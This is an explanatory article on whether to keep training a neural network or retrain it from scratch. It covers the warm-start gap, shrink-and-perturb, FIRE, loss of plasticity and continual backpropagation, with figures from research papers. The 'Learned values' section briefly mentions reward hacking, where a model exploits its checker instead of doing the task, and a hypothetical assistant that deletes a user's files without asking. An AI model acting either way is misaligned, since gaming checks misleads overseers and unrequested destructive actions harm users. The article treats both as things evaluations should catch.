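# Continued training versus retraining from scratch in neural networks

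## What is the difference between continuing training and starting again?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those weights using data. Developers who want a better network can train their existing one further, or discard its weights and train a new one. *Training from scratch* starts from new random weights, while a *warm start* uses the weights of an already trained network. Several methods combine the two by keeping part of the old network.

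The usual reason for keeping old weights is cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the training of its larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (weights), at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors. That comes to $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Starting again means paying most of such a bill a second time. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the other effects, good and bad, of keeping the old weights.

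### How training changes a network

The mechanics are easiest to see in a very small model. *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, trains a model with only three parameters on artificial data, so the correct values (2, −3.4 and 4.2) are known in advance. The two weights start as small random numbers, and the third parameter, a constant, starts at zero. Randomness is essential in networks with several layers, because units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

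Training then needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Here it is half the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. *Gradient descent* takes a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

and repeats this with one small batch of examples after another. The factor η is the *learning rate*. With η = 0.03 the loss in the textbook's example falls from about 16.6 to 0.00005, which is as low as the noise in the data allows, within seven or eight passes through the data. With η = 0.003 it still stands between 2 and 3 after ten passes. With η = 3 every step overshoots, the error roughly doubles each time, and the numbers soon overflow. For a network that already knows something, the learning rate also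 governs how far further training can carry it from its old weights.

Most large networks are trained with an *optimiser*, a more elaborate update rule that keeps running records of recent gradients alongside the weights. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide to the programming library PyTorch, advises saving this optimiser state as well as the weights if training is to be resumed. It notes that the resulting file, called a *checkpoint*, is often two to three times the size of the model alone.

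A falling loss shows only that the network is fitting its training examples, not that it will do well on new ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares a student who has memorised the answers to past exam papers with one who has learned the patterns. The first scores 100% on repeated questions but may struggle with new ones, while the second scores 90% on both. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on data held back from training. This is indispensable for deep networks because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes, they can usually fit every training example perfectly. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) compared image classifiers that all reached maximum accuracy on training data, and found that the warm-started one did worse on unseen images, a shortfall called the *warm-start gap*.

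### The stages of a language model's training

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training sequence for six open models. The largest began from random weights and learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage, *pretraining*, takes most of the computation and gives the model most of its knowledge. *Mid-training* used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with longer documents and more worked reasoning.

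*Post-training* then shaped how the model used its knowledge. The team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the results of the model's actions and training reinforces those that score well. They merged the specialists' weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations of good answers. Ettinger and colleagues followed the same broad order on a smaller scale, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, then a short stage on long documents before post-training.

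The terms "mid-training" and "continued pretraining" overlap. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between two others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, describes its mid-training as a form of continued pretraining. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, finds the distinction unclear but reports that "mid-training" usually refers to a planned stage in a model's original schedule, while "continued pretraining" usually means specialising a finished model, often somebody else's.

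Each training stage after the first starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so even a language model "trained from scratch" is warm-started at every later stage. A developer who wants a better model has to decide how many stages to go back.

### What each route carries over

Developers can reuse five things from an old network when they train its successor: its weights, optimiser state, training data, training recipe (the design, settings and order of stages) and outputs. The entries below describe common practice, but individual projects depart from it.

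| Route | Old weights | Old optimiser state | Old data and recipe | Old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All | Usually dropped | Seldom | No |
| Continual pretraining | All | Sometimes | In part | No |
| Enlargement, then training | All, inside a larger network | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Partial reset | Weakened, or kept in part | Usually dropped | Usually | No |
| Distillation into a new network | None needed | No | Often | Yes |
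| Training from scratch | None | No | Usually | Only through machine-written training data |

Fine-tuning is comparatively short further training on a small, specific dataset, while continual pretraining resumes large-scale training. Wolfe's example of the latter is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor made by training the existing model Kimi K2.5 further on mostly code. Developers often mix in some of the old training data, which is called *replay*. In the mid-training of *ZGCM-1*, replayed pretraining data made up 13% of the mixture at first and 9% by the end.

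Training can continue from the same weights with or without the saved optimiser state. The mid-training runs in *ArchSpace* (2026) restore that state, whereas Ash and Adams reset it each time they gave a classifier a new round of images. The choice can affect the result. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested both ways of resuming training on a small language model. Over seven runs, the average final score was 23.27 with a fresh optimiser and 23.92 with the old one (lower is better).

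Enlargement adds units or layers to the old network and then trains the whole network. A partial reset instead deliberately damages the old weights. Ash and Adams multiply every old weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise. The result is a warm start when λ is close to 1 and there is almost no noise, and it approaches a random initialisation as λ nears 0.

A new design can force a similar compromise. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that took only 5.69 billion parameters, about 2.3%, from its predecessor. The team copied the parts whose shape still matched and set the rest to random values. It also kept the predecessor's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because the weights attached to each token could not have been carried over without it. By weight count this is almost training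 from scratch, although the copied parts include what the older model had learned about individual tokens.

Distillation trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. No weights need to be copied between them, so the two may differ in size and design. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a related idea, that new game-playing agents should build on the work of old ones instead of always being trained from scratch. In one demonstration, an agent that started from an older, simpler one needed 50 million frames of play to nearly match the performance that the same design reached from scratch in 100 million.

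Training from scratch discards the weights and usually little else. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) changed the architecture of Olmo 3 and pretrained a new network, but kept nearly all of Olmo 3's settings, reused its mid-training data and applied its post-training recipe. A new network can also learn from the outputs of earlier models. About 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic, meaning they were generated by software, largely other language models. A fault that came from the data or the recipe may well return in a network that shares no weights with the old one.

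Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and supply new information in the prompt or an external memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares this option directly with weight updates.

### Four tests of the result

A network made by any of these routes can be judged in several ways. *Final performance* is its accuracy on unseen data when training ends, ideally compared with that of a network trained from scratch on the same data. *Plasticity* is its remaining ability to learn new material within a fixed training budget, which long training can erode. *Retention* is how well it keeps old abilities, and a severe loss of them is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures retention by taking the model's accuracy on each earlier task at the very end, subtracting its accuracy just after it learned that task, and averaging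 the differences, so a negative score means forgetting.

The fourth test, *sameness of behaviour*, is whether the new network does what the old one did, case by case. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple measure for classifiers. A *negative flip* is an example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of such examples in the whole test set.

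Suppose a classifier has learned to name animals from photographs taken by day, and its owner then obtains a second batch taken at night. On 500 unseen day photographs and 500 unseen night ones, the old network gets 450 and 300 right. After further training on both batches, it gets 450 and 430 right, so final performance has risen from 750 to 880 out of 1,000. Retention may still be imperfect, because the unchanged day score could hide 20 photographs that the network used to get right and now gets wrong, offset by 20 that are newly right. The product would then be worse for a user who relied on the first 20. None of these figures measures plasticity, which the owner would have to test by comparing how quickly this network and a fresh one learn a third batch. And if a network trained from scratch on both batches would have scored 900, the upgrade also falls short on final performance, even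 though it improves on the old version.

Such flips are common in practice. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) saw the same problem when they retrained classifiers on enlarged datasets, and reduced it by blending the new weights with the old (*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*).

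Large commercial models can also get worse at some questions while their average score rises. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three benchmarks, but on each one the rate of correct answers fell reliably, by at least 20 percentage points, for between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions. Some changes in behaviour are superficial. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when differences in surface format were ignored. Xu and Wu tested the models from outside, so their results show what customers experience at an upgrade, but not how OpenAI produced each model.

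### Learned values

*Learned values* are stable dispositions, acquired in training, to choose some outcomes or actions over others. This working definition leaves open whether a network wants anything. Researchers observe these dispositions only through behaviour, by putting a system in many situations where it could act in more than one way and looking for a consistent pattern.

High accuracy is poor evidence that a model's values have survived an upgrade, because accuracy only measures performance on questions that have a right answer. Suppose two versions of a coding assistant solve the same 90% of a set of programming problems, but only one asks before deleting a user's files. If none of the problems involves deleting anything, the two versions get the same score. The *K2-Horizon* team therefore evaluates safety separately from its capability benchmarks, and runs a separate audit for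 reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the checker instead of doing the task.

A change in behaviour also does not have to mean a change in values. An assistant that corrects an old mistake in arithmetic has changed its behaviour, but no one would say that its values had changed. Flip rates on images or exam questions therefore cannot show whether a system's values have changed. A test of values has to give the system the same choices before and after the upgrade, and these must be choices that skill alone does not decide.

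## Does a network that starts from old weights end up worse?

A network that starts from old weights often does end up worse, at least among small image classifiers trained with a plain recipe. It typically scores a few percentage points lower on unseen images than a network trained from scratch. The size of this warm-start gap depends a good deal on the training recipe, and some changes to the old weights remove most or all of it with little compute.

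### The experiment that defined the problem

Ash and Adams randomly split a set of training images into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it fitted those images, then continued training it on both halves. For comparison, they trained a second network, with new random weights, on both halves from the start. By the end, both networks had been trained on the same images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights.

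They used three kinds of classifier: ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network; a simpler three-layer network; and logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights. They trained each one with either SGD, which is gradient descent on small batches, or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives the percentage of unseen images each classified correctly from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

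| Classifier and optimiser | After the first half | Warm start, all data | From scratch, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 37.2 | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 37.9 | 39.6 | 40.5 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |

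The warm-started ResNet-18 improved when it got the second half of the data, but it finished 4.5 points behind the fresh network with SGD and 3.6 behind with Adam. The three-layer network gained almost nothing from the extra images. Logistic regression finished less than a point behind. Its loss is *convex*, or shaped like a single bowl, so the starting point mainly affects how long training takes. The loss of a deep network has many low points that fit the training images equally well but perform differently on unseen ones, and the starting weights help determine which of them training reaches.

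The gap also varied with the data. With ResNet-18 and Adam, it was 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 0.1 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that is easier to classify. The gap was larger when the first stage used a smaller share of the data.

Data arrive continuously in many real applications, so Ash and Adams also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in rounds, adding 1,000 new images each time and training to convergence. Warm starts made every round much faster, but the gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch widened as the data accumulated. A text classifier trained on film reviews showed the same pattern.

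Stopping the first stage early does not avoid the problem. When Ash and Adams switched to the full data after only a few epochs (passes through the first half), the final accuracy was still lower than with training from scratch. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this gap and found that 5 to 10 epochs with the Adam optimizer were enough to cause it, before the network had fitted all of its first images. The gap remained in larger networks, and splitting the data into more stages made the final result worse.

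To check whether poor settings explained the worse results, Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, varying them separately in each stage. Some warm-started networks matched networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the first stage. Their final weights also bore little resemblance to their starting weights, so the second stage had in effect overwritten the old network.

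The original experiments have clear limits. The images were small, and Ash and Adams did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of each image. They also kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it on a schedule, except in one appendix experiment, where the gap remained. A ResNet-18 trained with an ordinary modern recipe scores well over 90% on CIFAR-10, so the 56.2% in these experiments is far below normal.

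### Shrink and perturb

Most later researchers compare their remedies with *shrink and perturb*, the partial reset that Ash and Adams apply before each new round of training:

new weights = λ × old weights + noise

With λ = 0.6, every weight loses 40% of its size, which sounds like serious damage. In a simple network, however, the shrinking leaves every answer unchanged. Consider a network with L layers, no constant terms, and the ReLU function between layers, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

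outputs = W_L · ReLU(W_(L−1) · … ReLU(W_1 · x))

Here x is the input and each W is one layer's table of weights. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z), so if every W is multiplied by λ, the first layer's output is also multiplied by λ. The second layer multiplies by λ again, which scales its output by λ², and after L layers the factor is λ^L. This factor is the same for every class, so the same class still has the highest output.

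Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident. Classifiers turn outputs into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by their total. Suppose a three-layer network gives outputs of 5 and 2 for two classes. Shrinking the weights with λ = 0.6 multiplies both outputs by 0.6³ = 0.216, giving 1.08 and 0.43. The probability of the top class falls from 1/(1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.95 to 1/(1 + e^−0.65) ≈ 0.66.

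This affects how much the network learns from old and new images. Under the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient at the output for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. An old image that the network gets right with p = 0.95 contributes about 0.05. A new image with the same two outputs, whose correct class is the one that scored 2, contributes about 0.95, or 20 times as much. After shrinking, the old image contributes 0.34 and the new one 0.66, about twice as much. Ash and Adams measured a similar imbalance in a real ResNet. After a warm start, gradients from the new images were much larger than those from the old ones, and shrink-and-perturb brought them closer together.

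Noise helps when combined with shrinking but does poorly alone. In one test with SGD, a network trained from scratch reached 55.2% accuracy in 34 minutes, and a plain warm start reached 50.8% in under 14. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking raised the warm start to 54.4%, but training then took 165 minutes. In the experiment with 1,000 new images a round, shrinking with λ = 0.6 and adding a little noise matched the accuracy of training from scratch in much less time, and some smaller values of λ gave even higher accuracy.

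### Why the gap appears

Ash and Adams attribute the gap to the unbalanced gradients, but some of their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Shrinking only the last layer also lowers confidence, but neither that nor penalising confidence during training closed the gap. A ResNet also contains normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size and so undo much of the shrinking. The λ^L rule does not hold there, but shrink-and-perturb still works.

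A second explanation is memorisation. *DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) models an image as a mixture of features, which many images of a class share (a cat's face), and noise, which is unique to one image (the grass behind the cat). In this model, a network learns a feature only if it occurs in enough of the images that the network does not yet classify well. The network then memorises the remaining images by their noise, and memorised images stop producing gradients.

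Suppose a feature must occur in 50 such images to be learned, and each batch of data contains 30. A network trained from scratch on two batches gets 60 and learns the feature. A warm-started network has already memorised the first 30, so only the 30 new ones can help it learn the feature. That is too few, so it memorises those as well and fits every training image without ever learning the feature.

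Shin and colleagues derived a method from this that shrinks each weight vector by an amount that depends on how well its direction agrees with the current gradient, to remove memorised noise and keep features. On Tiny ImageNet, delivered in 50 portions, the method beat both training from scratch and shrink-and-perturb, and needed fewer training steps. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also describes shrink-and-perturb as a way of forgetting memorised noise. However, the gap does not require complete memorisation, since Berariu and colleagues found it in networks that had not yet fitted all their first images.

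A third explanation concerns the size of the training steps. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the output little or not at all, so what counts is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this the *effective learning rate*. For plain gradient descent it is

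effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the ordinary learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. For Adam the divisor is ‖θ‖. Weights tend to grow during training and schedules usually lower η, so by the time new data arrive the steps may be too small to replace what the network learned first.

If this is right, raising the effective learning rate again should close the gap. Lyle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then for 70 more on all of them. They "re-warmed" the learning rate at the start of the second stage, raising it again and then letting it decline, and they rescaled the weights throughout training to stop them growing. The networks then reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much of the data they had started with. Omitting either the re-warming or the rescaling made the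 result worse. In some configurations, the gap closed fully only when the learning rate's second peak was higher than its first.

Berariu and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that making the learning rate ten times larger in the second stage removed much of the gap. They suggested a somewhat different mechanism, in which a network that is already insensitive to irrelevant details gets less noisy gradients and so explores less before it settles. In both explanations, the second stage does not move the network far enough from where the first stage left it.

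The step-size explanation would also help explain why shrink-and-perturb works in ResNets. Multiplying the weights by 0.6 raises the effective learning rate under gradient descent by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, by the formula above, even where normalisation stops the scaling from changing the outputs.

Some evidence goes against a simple version of this explanation. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) looked for a measurement that predicts how badly a warm start turns out. They found no consistent relationship between accuracy on unseen images and the size of the weights, the share of active units, or a measure of how varied the network's internal features are. Still, re-warming is the more direct test, because it changes the suspected cause and lets researchers observe the result. That result is also compatible with memorisation, since small steps could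 be why memorised details stay in place.

Re-warming may not preserve the time saved by starting from old weights. Lyle and colleagues made the second stage of training as long as the first, and compared the resulting networks with ones that had trained on all the data in both stages. Their result therefore shows that a poor start need not do lasting harm, but not that the old weights saved any training. The settings search by Ash and Adams gives some reason to doubt that they did.

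### FIRE

Shrink-and-perturb needs a good value of λ. If λ is too high the gap remains, and if it is too low the network loses useful knowledge. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace this choice with a geometric rule. A layer's weight matrix W stretches some directions of its input and compresses others. A matrix that stretches every direction equally is a good starting point for training, and FIRE looks for the matrix with this property that is closest to the old one. The solution is

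new W = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

which keeps the directions in the old matrix but sets every stretch factor to 1. A final rescaling keeps the layer's signals at a suitable size.

Computing this exactly is slow for large matrices, so Han and colleagues approximate it by repeating a simple step that turns each stretch factor s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. On one image network, this took 0.06 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for Shin and colleagues' method. Han and colleagues also prove that more even stretching limits how sharply the loss can curve and keeps units from becoming inactive, two properties that other researchers have linked to a network's ability to keep learning.

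Han and colleagues tested FIRE in a hard version of the warm-start experiment, with 1,000 epochs on 10% of the data followed by 100 epochs on all of it. Of the methods they compared, FIRE gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16, an older and larger image network. On CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer (a design closer to that of language models), the method of Shin and colleagues did better than FIRE, and shrink-and-perturb did about as well. When the data arrived in ten stages, FIRE also avoided most of the sudden drop in accuracy that follows a full reset. Han and colleagues assume that the old training data is still available, so these results do not apply to a developer who has lost that data.

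### Does the gap survive an ordinary training recipe?

*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* argues that the earlier experiments left out standard practice, particularly data augmentation. With it included, the paper finds that warm starts generalise no worse than fresh ones. This holds for networks first trained from random weights, for fine-tuning pretrained models, and for training foundation models (large models meant for many uses).

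Lee and colleagues had reached a less favourable result. In their tests, augmentation brought warm-started networks close to fresh ones, and penalising large weights also helped, but a gap remained. Shrink-and-perturb worked better than either, and combining all three worked best. However, their first stage was far harsher than most developers would choose. It used only 10% of the images, and half of those had random labels. A network trained for a long time on a small sample with many wrong labels has more to unlearn than one that began with plenty of clean data.

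The size of the network may also matter. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) tests warm-started networks, which are trained on half the data and then on all of it. Penalising large weights was enough for most of the smaller ones to outperform networks trained from scratch. It gave no advantage in VGG-16, where shrink-and-perturb and resetting the last layer did well and occasionally beat training from scratch.

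The gap therefore seems real but avoidable. It is largest when the first stage of training is long and uses little data or mislabelled data, and a good ordinary training recipe may remove it entirely. This makes it hard to judge how much the newer remedies would add in practice, since Han and colleagues used no augmentation in their image experiments.

### Why pretraining still works

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is also a warm start, and it usually works well. This is consistent with the warm-start gap because the comparisons differ. A fine-tuned model is compared with a fresh network trained only on the small fine-tuning dataset, so the old weights contain information that the fresh network never gets. In the half-then-all experiment, the fresh network is trained on all the data that the warm-started one has used, so the old weights provide a head start but no additional information.

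Ash and Adams tested intermediate cases by training a ResNet on one image dataset and then on increasing fractions of another. When the second dataset was small, the warm start usually gave better accuracy. As it grew, there was often a point beyond which training from scratch did better, and with very dissimilar datasets training from scratch could be better at every size. They could not predict the size at which the better option would change. Shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as the better of the two options, so it removed the need to predict this.

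What the network is trained on first also matters. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) contrasts large models, where pretraining on a suitable objective speeds up later learning and improves generalisation, with cases where an unsuitable objective makes a network worse at adapting. Predicting the next word in varied text is suitable for many later tasks, much more so than fitting a few thousand images, some of them mislabelled.

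Han and colleagues tested this directly on a small language model with about 0.1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of those articles and other web pages. Continuing from the old weights worked less well the longer the first stage had lasted, much as in the image experiments. Yet resetting the model completely was worse still, and FIRE did better than either. The reset model probably did poorly because of limited training rather than missing data, since it had access to the old articles too. The image classifiers had time to fit their training sets almost perfectly, by which point a head start makes little difference, whereas a language model usually stops training while it is still improving.

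## Why do networks trained for a long time learn new things less well?

The warm-start experiments mostly involve one or a few more rounds of training. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, a standard network can get steadily worse at learning new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This is different from forgetting. A network that learns French and then German may keep all its French and still need more training to learn German than it would have needed earlier.

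Loss of plasticity also looks different from the warm-start gap, because the network often cannot fit even the new training data properly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem most systematically, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, and they say it is unclear whether it has the same cause as the warm-start gap.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

For their first test, Dohare and colleagues paired up classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of two-way problems, such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 small images and was then scored on 200 unseen ones. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. Scores reached 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were close to or below those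 of a linear network, which has only a single layer of weights.

The second test trained a ResNet-18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The network began with five classes and received five more at each stage, while still training on all the earlier ones, so forgetting played little part. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network did better up to about 40 classes, then fell increasingly behind, and with all 100 classes it finished 5% below the fresh one. Training included data augmentation and a learning rate that went back up at every stage, which both narrow the warm-start gap but did not prevent this decline over 20 stages.

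In the third test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When friction was constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. A learning robot's data keep changing even in an unchanging environment, because its behaviour determines what it experiences. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the robot both forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to relearn one. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, before such a collapse would appear.

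### What changes inside the network

With plain gradient descent, a network starting its thousandth task differs from a newly initialized one only in its weights. Small random weights must therefore have some property that makes learning easy and that training destroys. Researchers have proposed several candidates for this property.

All the units in a new network are in working order, but some can stop learning during training. A ReLU unit is "dead" if its total input is negative for every example, because the gradient for its incoming weights is then zero and training cannot change them. Dohare and colleagues observed this in a series of 800 tasks that used images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units died.

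Growing weights are another suspect, because they lower the effective learning rate.

Units can become redundant, too, when many of them respond to the same things. The *effective rank* of a layer estimates how many different signals it really carries:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Here p_k is the share of the layer's output that lies along the k-th of a set of independent directions. If four directions have 25% each, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could. That may be enough for the current task but is a poor starting point for learning the next one.

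The fourth proposal concerns *curvature*, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. When curvature is very uneven, gradient descent is slow because the most sharply curved direction limits the step size for the others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A learning rate of 0.01 removes all the error in the first direction in one step, but only 1% of the error in the second, which takes about 69 steps to halve. Large weights can make curvature more uneven. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* also summarises the related idea that long training flattens the loss in many directions, leaving fewer in which later training can make progress.

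In the scrambled-digit tasks, plasticity fell as dead units increased, weights grew and effective rank dropped. But these changes cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse, yet all three measures were about the same as without it.

The optimiser also matters. With Adam, about 60% of the units died and plasticity fell drastically. Adam sets its step size by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, a new gradient makes up 10% of the first average but only 0.1% of the second. If a large gradient G arrives after a long run of tiny ones, the ratio is about 0.1G / √(0.001G²) ≈ 3.2, so the weight moves by about three times the learning rate. If the new gradient makes up 1% of both averages, the ratio is 0.1.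 Giving new gradients the same weight in both averages in this way helped the walking robot considerably, although its performance still declined.

### Continual backpropagation and other remedies

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps supplying the network with new random units. (Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating gradients.) Every hidden unit has a *utility*, an estimate of how much it contributes to the next layer:

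new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × total size of its outgoing weights

After each ordinary training step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates the utilities.
2. It counts the units that are older than a set age, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
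3. When the total exceeds 1, it takes the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
4. It resets that unit's age and utility to zero and subtracts 1 from the total.

The last layer of the CIFAR-100 network had 512 units, and the replacement rate was 0.00001 per unit per step. The algorithm therefore replaced an average of about 0.005 units per step, or one unit roughly every 200 steps.

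A new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. It can still learn, since the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output, which is usually not zero. The algorithm can't replace the unit again until it reaches a minimum age, 1,000 steps in this case, which gives it time to become useful.

Continual backpropagation removed the whole shortfall on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet pairs, it was only slightly more accurate than a network given fresh weights for every task, but it learned much faster. Even on the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy in 10 epochs, compared with about 125 for the fresh network, so starting from the old weights still sped up learning. The method does not prevent forgetting, because it measures a unit's utility only on current data and may replace a unit that mattered for an old task.

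*L2 regularisation* is simpler. It adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each training step also pulls every weight slightly towards zero. With this penalty, accuracy on the ImageNet pairs kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the scrambled digits, it only slowed the decline, and units kept dying, while shrink-and-perturb, which also adds noise, prevented almost all of the decline. In the robot tasks, L2 regularisation prevented collapse only when it was so strong that the robots got stuck with mediocre ways of moving. Continual backpropagation with a weaker penalty worked better.

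Another remedy in reinforcement learning is to reset the network periodically. Many agents keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly. According to Dohare and colleagues, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found that many such agents do better if their networks are occasionally reset to random weights while the buffer is kept. The fresh network learns more from the stored experience than the old one could. This is a form of training from scratch, and it depends on keeping the old data. The walking robot had only a small buffer, so a full reset would have erased everything it had learned. The ReDo method resets only the inactive units. In a preliminary comparison on the robot, ReDo combined with L2 regularisation did much better than standard PPO but worse than L2 regularisation alone.

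Some newer methods also try to keep units useful. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (Kong, 2026) adds random units over time and removes dead ones at the start of each task. This preserves plasticity while keeping the network nearly the same size. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) instead adjusts how active each unit is by shifting its input.

Plasticity loss builds up over many tasks, so a developer who fine-tunes a model once or twice may not need methods to counter it. Dohare and colleagues do not expect large gains from their method when there are only a few tasks.

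### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight small models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table of weights attached to individual tokens. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and went through this cycle up to 48 times.

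At the end of each cycle, the team copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time. They plotted the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text during training and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. They also reset the optimiser before each language, so outdated optimiser records could not have caused any decline.

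In most models, training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. The area shrank by more than 1.5% in the largest model and by 0.5% in the one with 53 million parameters. Eventually it began to grow again in every model, and it generally did so later in larger ones. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took the lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a formula to it:

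T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of tasks before onset, where one task is 5 billion tokens of one language.

| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset by the formula (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
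| 314 million | 118 | 138 |
| 1 billion | not tested | about 360 |
| 7 billion | not tested | about 1,800 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, which puts the onset at 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model has seven times as many parameters, so its onset is 7^0.8269, or about 5, times later, at 9 trillion tokens.

These two figures extrapolate from eight data points to models about 3 and 22 times the size of the largest one tested, so they depend heavily on the choice of formula. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a curve in which onset rises with the logarithm of model size. It predicted points left out of the fit less accurately, with a typical error of 25 tasks instead of 18, but it would put the onset for 7 billion parameters at only 0.9 trillion tokens.

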